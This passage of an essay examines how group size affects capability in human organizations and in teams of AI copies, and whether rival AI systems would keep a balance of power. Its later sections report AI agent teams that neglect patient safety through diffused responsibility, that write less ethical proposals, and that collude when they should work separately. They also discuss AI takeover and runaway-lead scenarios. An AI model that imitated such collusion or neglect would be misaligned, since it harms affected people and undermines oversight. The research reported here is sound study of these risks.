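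Magnus Carlsen played a similar game in 2025 against more than 143,000 people. Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025) says that he was predicted to win easily, but the game ended in a draw after six and a half weeks. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* says that the game used Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that nobody can rely on memorized openings. The crowd voted on each move with advice from five coaches, one of them a grandmaster. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being chosen. The crowd cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move, which is about one in nine of those who signed up.

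One draw doesn't show that the crowd was Carlsen's equal. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 240 points below him would average about a fifth of a point per game against him, for example by drawing two games in five and losing the rest. The crowd may therefore have played no better than its strongest coach. Larger crowds don't reliably do better either. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11.

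### How a group can do better than its best member

Miles describes several ways a group can combine its members' abilities. The first is specialization. A rocket company can employ one person who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics, and together they know more than any single engineer. This gives the company a broader range of abilities than one person has, but no greater ability in any one subject.

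A group can also collect many suggestions and use the best. Miles imagines that the quality of each suggestion varies randomly around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the group always picks the best one. Under those assumptions, the average quality of the chosen suggestion is:

| Number of suggestions | Average quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
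| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 |

(Miles reports smaller gains from his own simulation, about 25% for a hundred people, which would fit a standard deviation of 10.) Going from 100 people to 1,000 improves the result by only about 10%, which corresponds to an exponent *a* of about 0.04 in the formula *q* × *N*^*a*. The exact figure depends on the arbitrary scale used to measure quality, but gains shrink quickly on any reasonable scale.

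Miles thinks even this model is too generous. People with similar training tend to suggest similar things, so a team of a thousand may effectively be much smaller. The group also has to recognize the best suggestion. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

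Kasparov's opponents lost partly for this reason. Computer analysis later proved that the game was still a draw before the World Team's 54th move. One of the four experts, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the crowd didn't know it was the right one and chose Krush's suggestion, which lost. This problem disappears when answers are easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a key opens a lock, so a thousand people trying different keys get through them almost a thousand times as fast as one person.

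Finally, a group can divide work to finish it sooner. Miles distinguishes *throughput*, the amount of work a group completes in a given time, from *latency*, the time it takes to respond to one thing. Hiring improves only throughput, and he thinks companies' slow responses are one reason governments can control them.

### Communication and effort

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why each added programmer contributes less as a team grows. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate. Three people form three pairs, four form six, and a hundred form 4,950.

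Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it talking with each teammate. Each conversation takes half an hour from two people, so the team loses one hour of work.

| People | Pairs | Hours left for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 630 |
| 81 | 3,240 | 0 |

The team gets the most work done with 40 or 41 people, and each person added beyond that reduces its total output. With 81 people, everyone spends the whole week talking.

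Real organizations avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom. The same 81 people could form nine teams of nine, each with a representative who also talks to the other eight representatives. That leaves 36 pairs in each team and 36 among the representatives, 360 in all, so the organization has 2,880 hours a week for other work instead of none. This works only if the teams' tasks are fairly separate. Brooks thought software had too many connections between its parts to divide so neatly.

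Fred Brooks's best-known conclusion, Brooks's Law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and much of what causes the delay is temporary. New programmers need training, which takes experienced ones away from their work, and the manager has to divide the job again. In his example, three people have fallen a month behind on a four-month project. The manager adds two more, but one of the original three spends a month training them, and the project finishes no sooner than it would have without them. These delays limit how quickly a human organization can grow, but not how large it can become over many years.

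People may also try less hard in groups. In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people could pull or push a load. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that people pulling a rope alone averaged 63 kg of force, while groups of three managed 160 kg and groups of eight 248 kg. Each person in a group of eight therefore contributed about half as much force as a person pulling alone. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) reports that Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, although he knew that motivation could matter too.

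Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated the two causes. They first had 17 groups of six students pull a rope in different combinations. Students pulled at 91% of their solo strength in pairs, 82% in threes and 78% in sixes. The researchers then blindfolded 36 other students one at a time, while assistants behind them pretended to pull by swaying the rope and making sounds of effort. With nobody to coordinate with, the students still pulled at only 85% of their solo strength when they thought they were in a group of three, and 86% when they thought they were in a group of six.

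Comparing the two results for six people suggests that reduced effort caused about 14 of the 22 percentage points lost. Ingham and colleagues warn that this split is approximate because the procedures differed slightly. Latane and colleagues add that students who thought they were pulling alone also thought more people were watching them, which might have made them try harder. In their second experiment, Latane and colleagues kept the audience the same size and had students shout while wearing blindfolds and headphones. The students still made less effort when they thought others were shouting too. Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem.

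These losses are real but fairly small. Six people at an average of 78% of their solo force pull 4.7 times as hard as one person, so *a* is about 0.86. The loss per person barely grew after the third member, so going from three people to six nearly doubled the force. Ringelmann's group of eight implies a lower *a*, about 0.66, but Ingham and colleagues suspect that his cruder equipment caused some of the losses. Rope-pullers also gain nothing from specialization and get no pay for pulling harder, so a factory might do better.

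### What is lost between the top and the bottom

Splitting people into teams reduces the number of conversations they need, but a large organization then needs layers of managers to connect the teams. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that some of what the leader intended is lost at each layer. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a story or picture from one to the next. In one case, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat.

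Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model. Each subordinate carries out a share *c* of a superior's intentions, each manager supervises *s* people, and there are *k* steps from the leader down to the workers. The organization then has *s*^*k* workers, who carry out a share *c*^*k* of the leader's intentions, so its output is proportional to (*c* × *s*)^*k*.

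If *s* = 10 and *c* = 0.9, an organization with six steps has a million workers, and 0.9^6, or 53%, of the leader's intentions reach them. If a perfectly directed worker would produce goods worth twice their wage, and managers cost nothing, the organization would make a small profit. A seventh step would reduce the share to 48%, and the organization would lose money on every worker. Williamson concluded that this kind of loss of the leader's intentions limits the size of firms.

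But the limit comes from wages, because output keeps growing. Each new layer gives the organization ten times as many workers and nine times the output, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.95. For *a* to be as low as 0.5, each step would have to lose more than two-thirds of the leader's intentions. An army doesn't have to make a profit, so a government that could raise the money might keep adding soldiers long after a company would have stopped hiring. Losing part of the leader's intentions matters more for clever plans than for routine work, because soldiers who receive only half of a complicated plan may defeat its purpose.

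Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz disputed the model in 1978, arguing that the limit depends on how managers supervise and could disappear if workers never knew when someone was checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that conclusion and go further than Williamson, arguing that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a manager who knows too little asks the wrong questions and then learns even less. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, but only after they assumed that poor questions produce disproportionately poor answers. In an earlier version without that assumption, control varied but never collapsed.

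### Falling returns over time

Research seems to offer strong evidence for diminishing returns. Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an early version of the paper, puts the fall in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other industries.

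Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that each doubling of chip density is a bigger step than the last. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling added far more than the first had. On this view, it is hardly surprising that the later doubling took more people. But even if research has become much harder, that doesn't show that large teams are inefficient.

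The difference is like that between a deep mine and a crowded one. As a mine gets deeper, each miner brings up less ore every year, but ten miners may still bring up ten times as much as one. In a crowded mine, people get in each other's way, and ten bring up less than ten times as much even on the first day. Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had earlier used a growth model that keeps the two effects apart:

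new ideas per year = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes the effect of having more people work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The findings on chips mainly concern *φ*, whereas the third premise concerns *λ*. If two laboratories face the same problem today, its difficulty slows both by the same proportion.

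Even if teams of any size worked with perfect efficiency, harder research could still help keep rivals in balance, because it slows the leader more than followers who can copy its discoveries.

### Large firms and cities

If *a* were 0.5 for ordinary business, an employer with over two million staff would be very hard to explain. Output per worker is proportional to *N*^(*a* − 1), so at *a* = 0.5 each worker in a firm of a million would produce about a thirtieth as much as a worker in a firm of a thousand. The larger firm could not pay normal wages. Yet *The Employer Size-Wage Effect* (Brown and Medoff, 1989) found that large employers pay more than small ones, even for workers with similar measured skills. Some large firms may survive by charging high prices or bargaining down their suppliers, but that could hardly make up for a thirtyfold disadvantage in output per worker.

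Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, studied 784 large American manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale reduced their growth and profits, while economies of scale increased them. A company that buys in bulk, spreads the cost of a design over millions of sales and lets its divisions run themselves may gain more from its size than it loses. The diseconomies that Buterin relies on may therefore slow a large organization's growth without stopping it.

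Cities benefit even more from having more people. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, found that total wages in American cities grew roughly in proportion to population raised to the power 1.12, and new patents to the power 1.27. A city twice as large would therefore have about 9% more in wages and 21% more patents per person. More people nearby make it easier to find the right colleague, supplier or customer.

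The size of this effect is uncertain. Able people often move to large cities, which would raise wages there even if city life made nobody more productive. Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, tried many ways of drawing city boundaries in England and Wales and found that most measures grew only in proportion to population. A city is also not a collective agent, since its residents choose whom to work with and nobody has to turn a single plan into orders for everyone. An organization that tried to direct a whole city's work might lose much of the benefit.

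The premise of diminishing returns therefore holds strongly for strategy, where *a* seems to be close to zero, and only weakly for work that divides well, where *a* is probably not far below 1. If *a* is 0.95, a firm of 10,000 people is 8.9 times as capable as a firm of 1,000, and ten firms of 1,000 that pooled their efforts perfectly would be only slightly more capable than the large one. Diminishing returns would therefore do almost nothing to help a smaller firm compete in making weapons or moving supplies. It would have to grow or form an alliance to match the large firm's production, but a few good strategists might be enough to match its planning.

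## What adding more copies of an AI yields

A company can add copies of an AI system without hiring or training anyone, but a thousand copies may not achieve much more than one. *AI Colonies Are Coming* (Giansiracusa, 2026) argues that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Evidence supports both views, because the result depends on whether the copies all answer the same question or do different parts of a job.

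### Effective team size

If thirty thermometers each have their own random fault, averaging their readings cancels most of the error. But if they all read two degrees too high, so does the average, and one thermometer would have done almost as well. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula from 1965 covers everything between these extremes:

effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between members' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each member's error has variance *σ*², the average of *N* members' errors has variance *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*, and the average of *n* independent members' errors has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula for effective team size.

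With *ρ* = 0.2, thirty copies count as 30/6.8, or about 4.4. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so no number of copies can count as more than 5.

| Correlation between errors | 30 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.2, going from 30 copies to 1,000 increases the team's effective size by only 13%. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 nearly triples the effective size of a team of 30.

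Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because the software picks each word partly at random. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show that when copies work separately, their correlation depends on how unevenly difficult the questions are for the model. If *p* is the chance that one copy gets a given question right, and *p̄* is the average of *p* over all questions, then

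*ρ* = variance of *p* / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of being right on every question, *ρ* is 0, and a majority vote among many copies will almost always be right. If the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, *ρ* is 1, and a vote among a million copies is no more accurate than a single copy.

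### When every copy answers the same question

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 freely available models with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in teams of up to 30 copies. They borrowed two terms from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a *disjunctive* task, the group succeeds if one member finds the right answer and the others recognize it. In a *compensatory* task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors can cancel out.

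Primary-school maths problems are a disjunctive task, meaning that a group succeeds if any member does. A single copy was right 34% of the time on average. At least one of thirty copies was right on 54% of the problems, and all thirty failed on the rest. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, at least one of the thirty would have been right almost every time.

Voting captured almost none of the improvement from 34% to 54%. A large vote picks the model's most common answer, which is wrong on many problems. An owner who could check answers easily, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof, could pick the right one and gain the full 20 points.

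The researchers also let the copies see one another's answers and revise their own. Accuracy on the same maths problems rose by 26.5 points when a copy had one teammate and by 26.6 points when it had 29, so almost all of the improvement came from having another try. In the first round, models had to answer before giving any explanation, so revising was often their first chance to reason.

In the compensatory task, the models made rough numerical estimates about subjects such as physics and geography. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 32% of the time, and the average of thirty copies did so 33% of the time. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared on a given question, which averaging can't remove. Some of this error may come from the test itself, since a few of its reference answers are implausible. But human crowds can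 do far better when their members' errors differ. In 1907 Francis Galton found that when visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their median guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight.

### Debate among copies

In an earlier paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how effective team size changes when copies discuss their answers. They used 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, 1,017 maths word problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Most tests used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but they repeated some with other models, including one with 32 billion. Teams ranged from 1 to 30 copies. Each copy answered alone and then had two chances to revise its answer after reading everyone else's.

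The researchers allowed the correlation to change with team size, according to *ρ* = *cN*^(−*β*), and fitted *c* and *β* to the results. There are three possible regimes:

- *Hard ceiling* (*β* = 0). The correlation stays the same as the team grows, so the effective size never exceeds 1/*c*.
- *Sublinear growth* (*β* between 0 and 1). The effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly, roughly as *N*^*β*/*c*.
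- *Linear growth* (*β* of 1 or more). The correlation falls fast enough for the effective size to grow in proportion to the team.

Debating made the copies' answers more alike. It capped their effective size at about 1.2 for the multiple-choice and science questions and about 1.8 for the maths problems. When each copy instead reviewed only its own earlier answer to a maths problem, thirty copies reached an effective size of about 6.

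Debating didn't make the copies much more accurate than working alone would have. In maths, accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% whether the copies debated or reviewed their own work. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a placebo, in which copies read answers to unrelated questions. In maths, the placebo had nearly the same effect on effective team size as self-review.

These figures measure the variety of a team's answers, so a team whose members all gave the right answer would have an effective size of one. The 32-billion-parameter model had ceilings of only 1.0 to 1.3, partly because its copies were more often right. Variety can also be worthless, as much of the extra variety from self-review consisted of different wrong numbers. When the researchers counted only whether each answer was right, every method hit a hard ceiling.

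Longer discussion can make answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) put one to eight copies of a model in a group chat for three rounds, after which one copy wrote the final answer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters never did better in a group than alone. Models with about 70 billion improved at first, then got worse as the group grew. In one test, a Qwen model got 61% of algebra questions right with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. That test had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the drop from four copies to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. A larger drop on logical reasoning, where eight copies of a Llama model scored 27 points lower than one, is harder to dismiss.

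Better methods of choosing among the copies' answers can find some correct ones that majority voting misses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied cases where most copies shared the same faulty reasoning and a minority was right. They gave another AI system the arguments from the points where the copies began to disagree and asked it which was sounder. It found the right answer in 65% of these cases on primary-school maths and 82% on competition maths. The method can't help when every copy has made the same mistake.

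### Mixing different models

Using different models reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. When Bertalanič and Fortuna formed teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, from three different companies, the ceilings rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions, from 1.8 to 2.9 on the maths problems and from 1.2 to 1.8 on the science questions. Mixing models was the only change they tried that clearly helped. In their later study, mixed teams beat their strongest member at estimation but never did so on disjunctive tasks.

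Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading American and Chinese ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Choosing among the models' answers can't solve a problem that all of them get wrong. Even when at least one model is right, it is hard to know which to trust. Chen trained a program to pick one of 15 models for each question, and the chosen models' answers were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. A company that wants an independent check on its own copies should therefore use another developer's model, but it can't expect that model to catch every mistake the copies share.

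### Dividing the work

In all these experiments, every copy was given the same question, and several of the experiments used small models. They show how useful a committee of copies might be, but provide little evidence about a workforce whose members do different jobs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of up to four agents on longer tasks, such as searching the web, fixing software and analysing companies. They compared 260 combinations of task, model and form of organization, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some let agents talk to one another, and some collected the work of agents that never communicated.

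On financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 35% for one agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator. One agent could study the news about a merger while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent. Teams whose agents didn't communicate did worst, with a success rate of 17% compared with 57% for a single agent.

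For example, the researchers' records show a single agent making a stone wall by looking up the recipe, laying out the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third was doing anything necessary. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents had nothing to gain from working at the same time.

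Averaged across tasks, teams were 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent can solve about 45% of a set of tasks. This threshold is rough, because their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results. On office tasks, for example, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, yet a team whose agents could all talk to one another did slightly better.

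The experiment also gave each team the same total computation as the single agent, so each member had less time to think. This is the right comparison for an owner with a fixed number of chips, who must choose between more copies and longer thought. But it underestimates what an owner would gain by buying more chips to run more copies.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had 1 to 32 agents develop web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, and the researchers attribute the rise in larger teams to coordination. They measured resource use in this test, not software quality, so it doesn't show that eight agents built the best applications.

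### Teams of hundreds and thousands

Teams of copies can take on larger projects when the work divides well. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The resulting compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

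The software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser, but Fortune (2026) described the result as buggy and incomplete, and such projects as expensive. Cursor then redesigned how its agents worked together. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares how well the old and new designs rebuilt the database program SQLite using only its documentation. Both designs used the same models and had the same time limit.

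With the model Grok 4.5, the new design passed 80% of a hidden set of tests within four hours. Cursor had to stop the old design before two hours had passed, by which time its agents had caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents make incompatible changes to the same code. The new design had fewer than 1,000 in four hours, according to Hyrax (2026), which relays Cursor's figures.

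Cursor had raised *a* in the formula *q* × *N*^*a* without changing the quality of its models. In the new design, some agents plan and never write code, while others each carry out one narrow task. Lin suspects that this helps mainly because no agent has to keep track of the whole project, and less because the agents work in parallel. An earlier design relied on one agent to combine all the agents' changes, but The Decoder reports that it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

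The new system could handle about 1,000 code changes a second, while the browser project had peaked at about 1,000 an hour. At that speed, two planners can build the same feature in incompatible ways before either discovers what the other is doing. The amount of activity is also a poor measure of how much gets done. Hyrax reports that in another pair of runs, the old design needed 64,305 lines of code for the database and the new one needed only 9,908.

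The largest of these teams worked on mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Dozens of agents and a researcher had produced it in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 copies of a newer model, one leading and 999 helping, then produced their own version in 28.7 hours. They were about nine times as fast, generated a third as much text and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

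If "dozens" means 50, a team twenty times as large worked nine times as fast, which would make *a* about 0.74. But the larger team also had a better model, a list of 59 intermediate results to aim for, and 47 smaller results already proved in the first project. Nobody has published a comparison of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model doing the same large job under equal conditions, so there is no reliable value of *a* for teams of this size.

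Dividing work can also improve its quality. According to Doubleword, the Chinese developer Moonshot found that a system with parallel helpers finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on a test of difficult web searches.

### Whether copies take responsibility and cooperate

Bostrom expected that a clan of copies with a common goal would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that copies of a well-behaved model can behave much worse in a team than alone. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, each as a single agent and as a team of one manager and eight programmers.

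One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. Each program therefore had to either let more patients die than the instructions allowed or go over budget.

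With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. Teams of the next two models were about 35 points worse than single agents, and teams of the two weakest were only about 1 and 5 points worse. But on a second task, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, the Mythos team was only 3 points worse than a single agent, while the other teams were 12 to 17 points worse. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how its copies will behave on another.

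Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI system to read the agents' records of their work. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team, though similar behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task. Each copy kept to its own part of the job and none took charge of the whole, a problem the researchers call *diffusion of responsibility*.

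People also make less effort in groups, but these copies could fail without being lazy, because a copy that does exactly what it was told can ignore a danger outside its assignment. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any part of it.

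A human organization has to find such a person and convince the others to listen. An owner of copies can create one with a few lines of instructions, or choose not to. Someone with harmful aims might divide a project so that no copy considers the overall result its responsibility. On ten consulting jobs, some as dubious as evading sanctions, teams of copies of an older Claude model wrote less ethical proposals than a single copy did. Human staff may check a ruler by refusing to take part in something terrible, and a team of copies with divided work could be a weaker check than one copy working alone.

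Copies can also work together when nobody wants them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many AI agents cooperated when they should have been working separately. So an owner can't assume that copies will cooperate when it wants them to, and only then.

### Which human limits apply to copies

Adding copies of an AI is no better than adding people at speeding up work whose steps must be done in order. Copies also have to read each other's messages, which takes time and computation. In Li and colleagues' group chat, where every copy read what all the others had written, the total time and computation spent reading grew with the square of the number of copies. Dividing copies into small groups reduces the reading, as it does for people, but a coordinator can still become a bottleneck.

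An organization can grow faster by adding copies of an AI than by hiring people. A new copy needs none of the training that the new programmers Brooks described needed. It still has to learn what the project has done so far, but it can read the notes in minutes.

An owner of AI copies can also experiment with how they are organized. Cursor gave the same models the same job under two organizational designs and compared the results within hours. A company can't rerun a year with the same employees under a different hierarchy. An owner of copies could try hundreds of structures and keep the best, so *a* may rise well above its present value even if the models stop improving.

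Overlapping errors are a bigger problem for copies than for people. Human colleagues have different educations and experiences, so one often notices a mistake that another has missed, but a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same mistake. A weaker opponent could benefit from this, because a trick that fools one copy would probably fool most of the others, and the owner might not notice until it had worked many times.

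The value of Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would therefore depend on the job. They could write software, search for flaws in it or design equipment on a scale that no human organization could match, especially where tests expose bad work. They would help less with choosing a strategy, because usually no test can identify the best plan in advance. The experiments with shared questions suggest that *a* is close to zero for such judgements, as it seems to be for people. A million copies of a mediocre strategist would probably choose much the same plan as one copy, but would have enormous resources to carry it out.

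## Whether rival AI systems would restore a balance

An organization that ran a million copies of a capable AI would be far stronger than one that ran none, but its rivals could run copies too. If every side had equally good AI, none would gain an advantage from the AI's quality, and competition between firms and states would continue with higher stakes.

There are good reasons to expect rival AI systems to restore a balance. Several companies already build leading systems, and they buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire from the same small group of researchers. Companies that follow the leader can also spend less, because they can see which ideas worked and don't have to pay for the ones that failed. AI could even make rivals more alike than people ever did, since two governments running the same openly available model would have exactly equal minds, while two armies never have exactly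 the same mix of talented officers.

On this view, people could be much less clever than the strongest machine and still be safe, as long as they had comparable machines on their side. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix flaws that someone else's AI could discover, and auditors may soon need it to catch fraud too fast and subtle for people to notice. But this works only if nobody's AI gets too far ahead of the others.

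### How a small lead grows

Let *x* be the capability of an organization's AI, and suppose the AI helps to improve itself. Whether a lead over rivals grows then depends on how the speed of improvement, *dx/dt*, changes as *x* increases.

If capability *x* grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that *dx/dt* = *rx*, it grows exponentially. When two rivals have the same *r*, the ratio of their capabilities stays fixed. A leader at 2 and a follower at 1 reach 4 and 2, then 8 and 4.

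Now suppose that *dx/dt* = *x*², so that doubling an AI's capability makes it improve four times as fast. An AI that starts at *x*₀ then has the capability

*x* = 1/(1/*x*₀ − *t*)

at time *t*. Starting again from 2 and 1 gives:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

By *t* = 0.4 a twofold lead has become sixfold, although both organizations follow the same rule. At *t* = 0.5 the leader's capability would be infinite. That is impossible, so a shortage of chips, electricity or ideas would have to slow the leader before then.

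The follower in this example is always half a unit of time behind. It reaches 2, where the leader began, at *t* = 0.5. But the leader achieves more and more during that delay. In Yudkowsky's example, too, a two-month lead mattered far more when AI improved quickly. Diffusion therefore has to speed up as much as progress does to preserve a balance.

Relative leads can also shrink. If *dx/dt* = √*x*, proportional growth slows as size increases, and after four units of time the same two rivals stand at 11.7 and 9. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find, which would tend to shrink leads in this way. A relative lead widens only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

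Vitalik Buterin, who argued that diffusion and diseconomies of scale restrain large organizations, drew the same distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He thought the worst case was a sudden jump, such as discovering nanotechnology or a way to get a hundred times as much computing power. Whoever made the first such discovery could use it to make the others before anyone else, so even a tiny lead might be decisive.

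Amodei, who imagined the country of geniuses in a data centre, also worries about a runaway advantage, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He considers whether nuclear deterrence or defensive technology might protect countries that fall behind. He fears that powerful AI could undermine deterrence by finding hidden submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons or disabling the satellites that detect launches. A takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might also never present a clear moment for retaliation. He thinks defensive technology, such as drones to fight drones, would work only for a country with comparably powerful AI.

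Even steady exponential growth preserves a balance only if rivals grow at the same rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another tenfold, the second gains on the first by a factor of about 2.9 each year, so it would almost catch up in one year if it started at a third of the size. Revenue matters because companies use it to buy chips. Such differences may not last, since Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows 47% growth over the previous quarter, which would be 4.7-fold over a year if it continued.

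### How close the leading laboratories are

The leading companies' public models have stayed close in ability. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reported that Google's new model scored 53 on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous large model had scored only 30, so the company had caught up from far behind. But by November, Artificial Analysis had given Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. The index doesn't measure how much more a company with such a lead could achieve in research or a conflict.

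The lead has also changed hands. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled about a year later, and it caught up. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to benefit from the same training method.

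A single speed-up of this kind gives a limited lead. Suppose two laboratories start level, and one doubles its speed a year before the other. At the end of that year, the leader is ahead by a year's progress at the original speed. The follower then doubles its speed too, so it can reach the leader's current position in six months, and it stays six months behind unless something else changes.

All these scores are for models that companies have released or let outsiders test. A company can use a much better model internally for months, while rivals can't study its answers and customers can't rent it. Planned Obsolescence warns that a leading company might refuse to sell its best system even to its own government and use it to develop weapons. Two companies with similar public scores could therefore have internal models that differ greatly in ability. The real gap could also be smaller than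 the scores suggest, because the company that seems to be behind may be holding back a better model.

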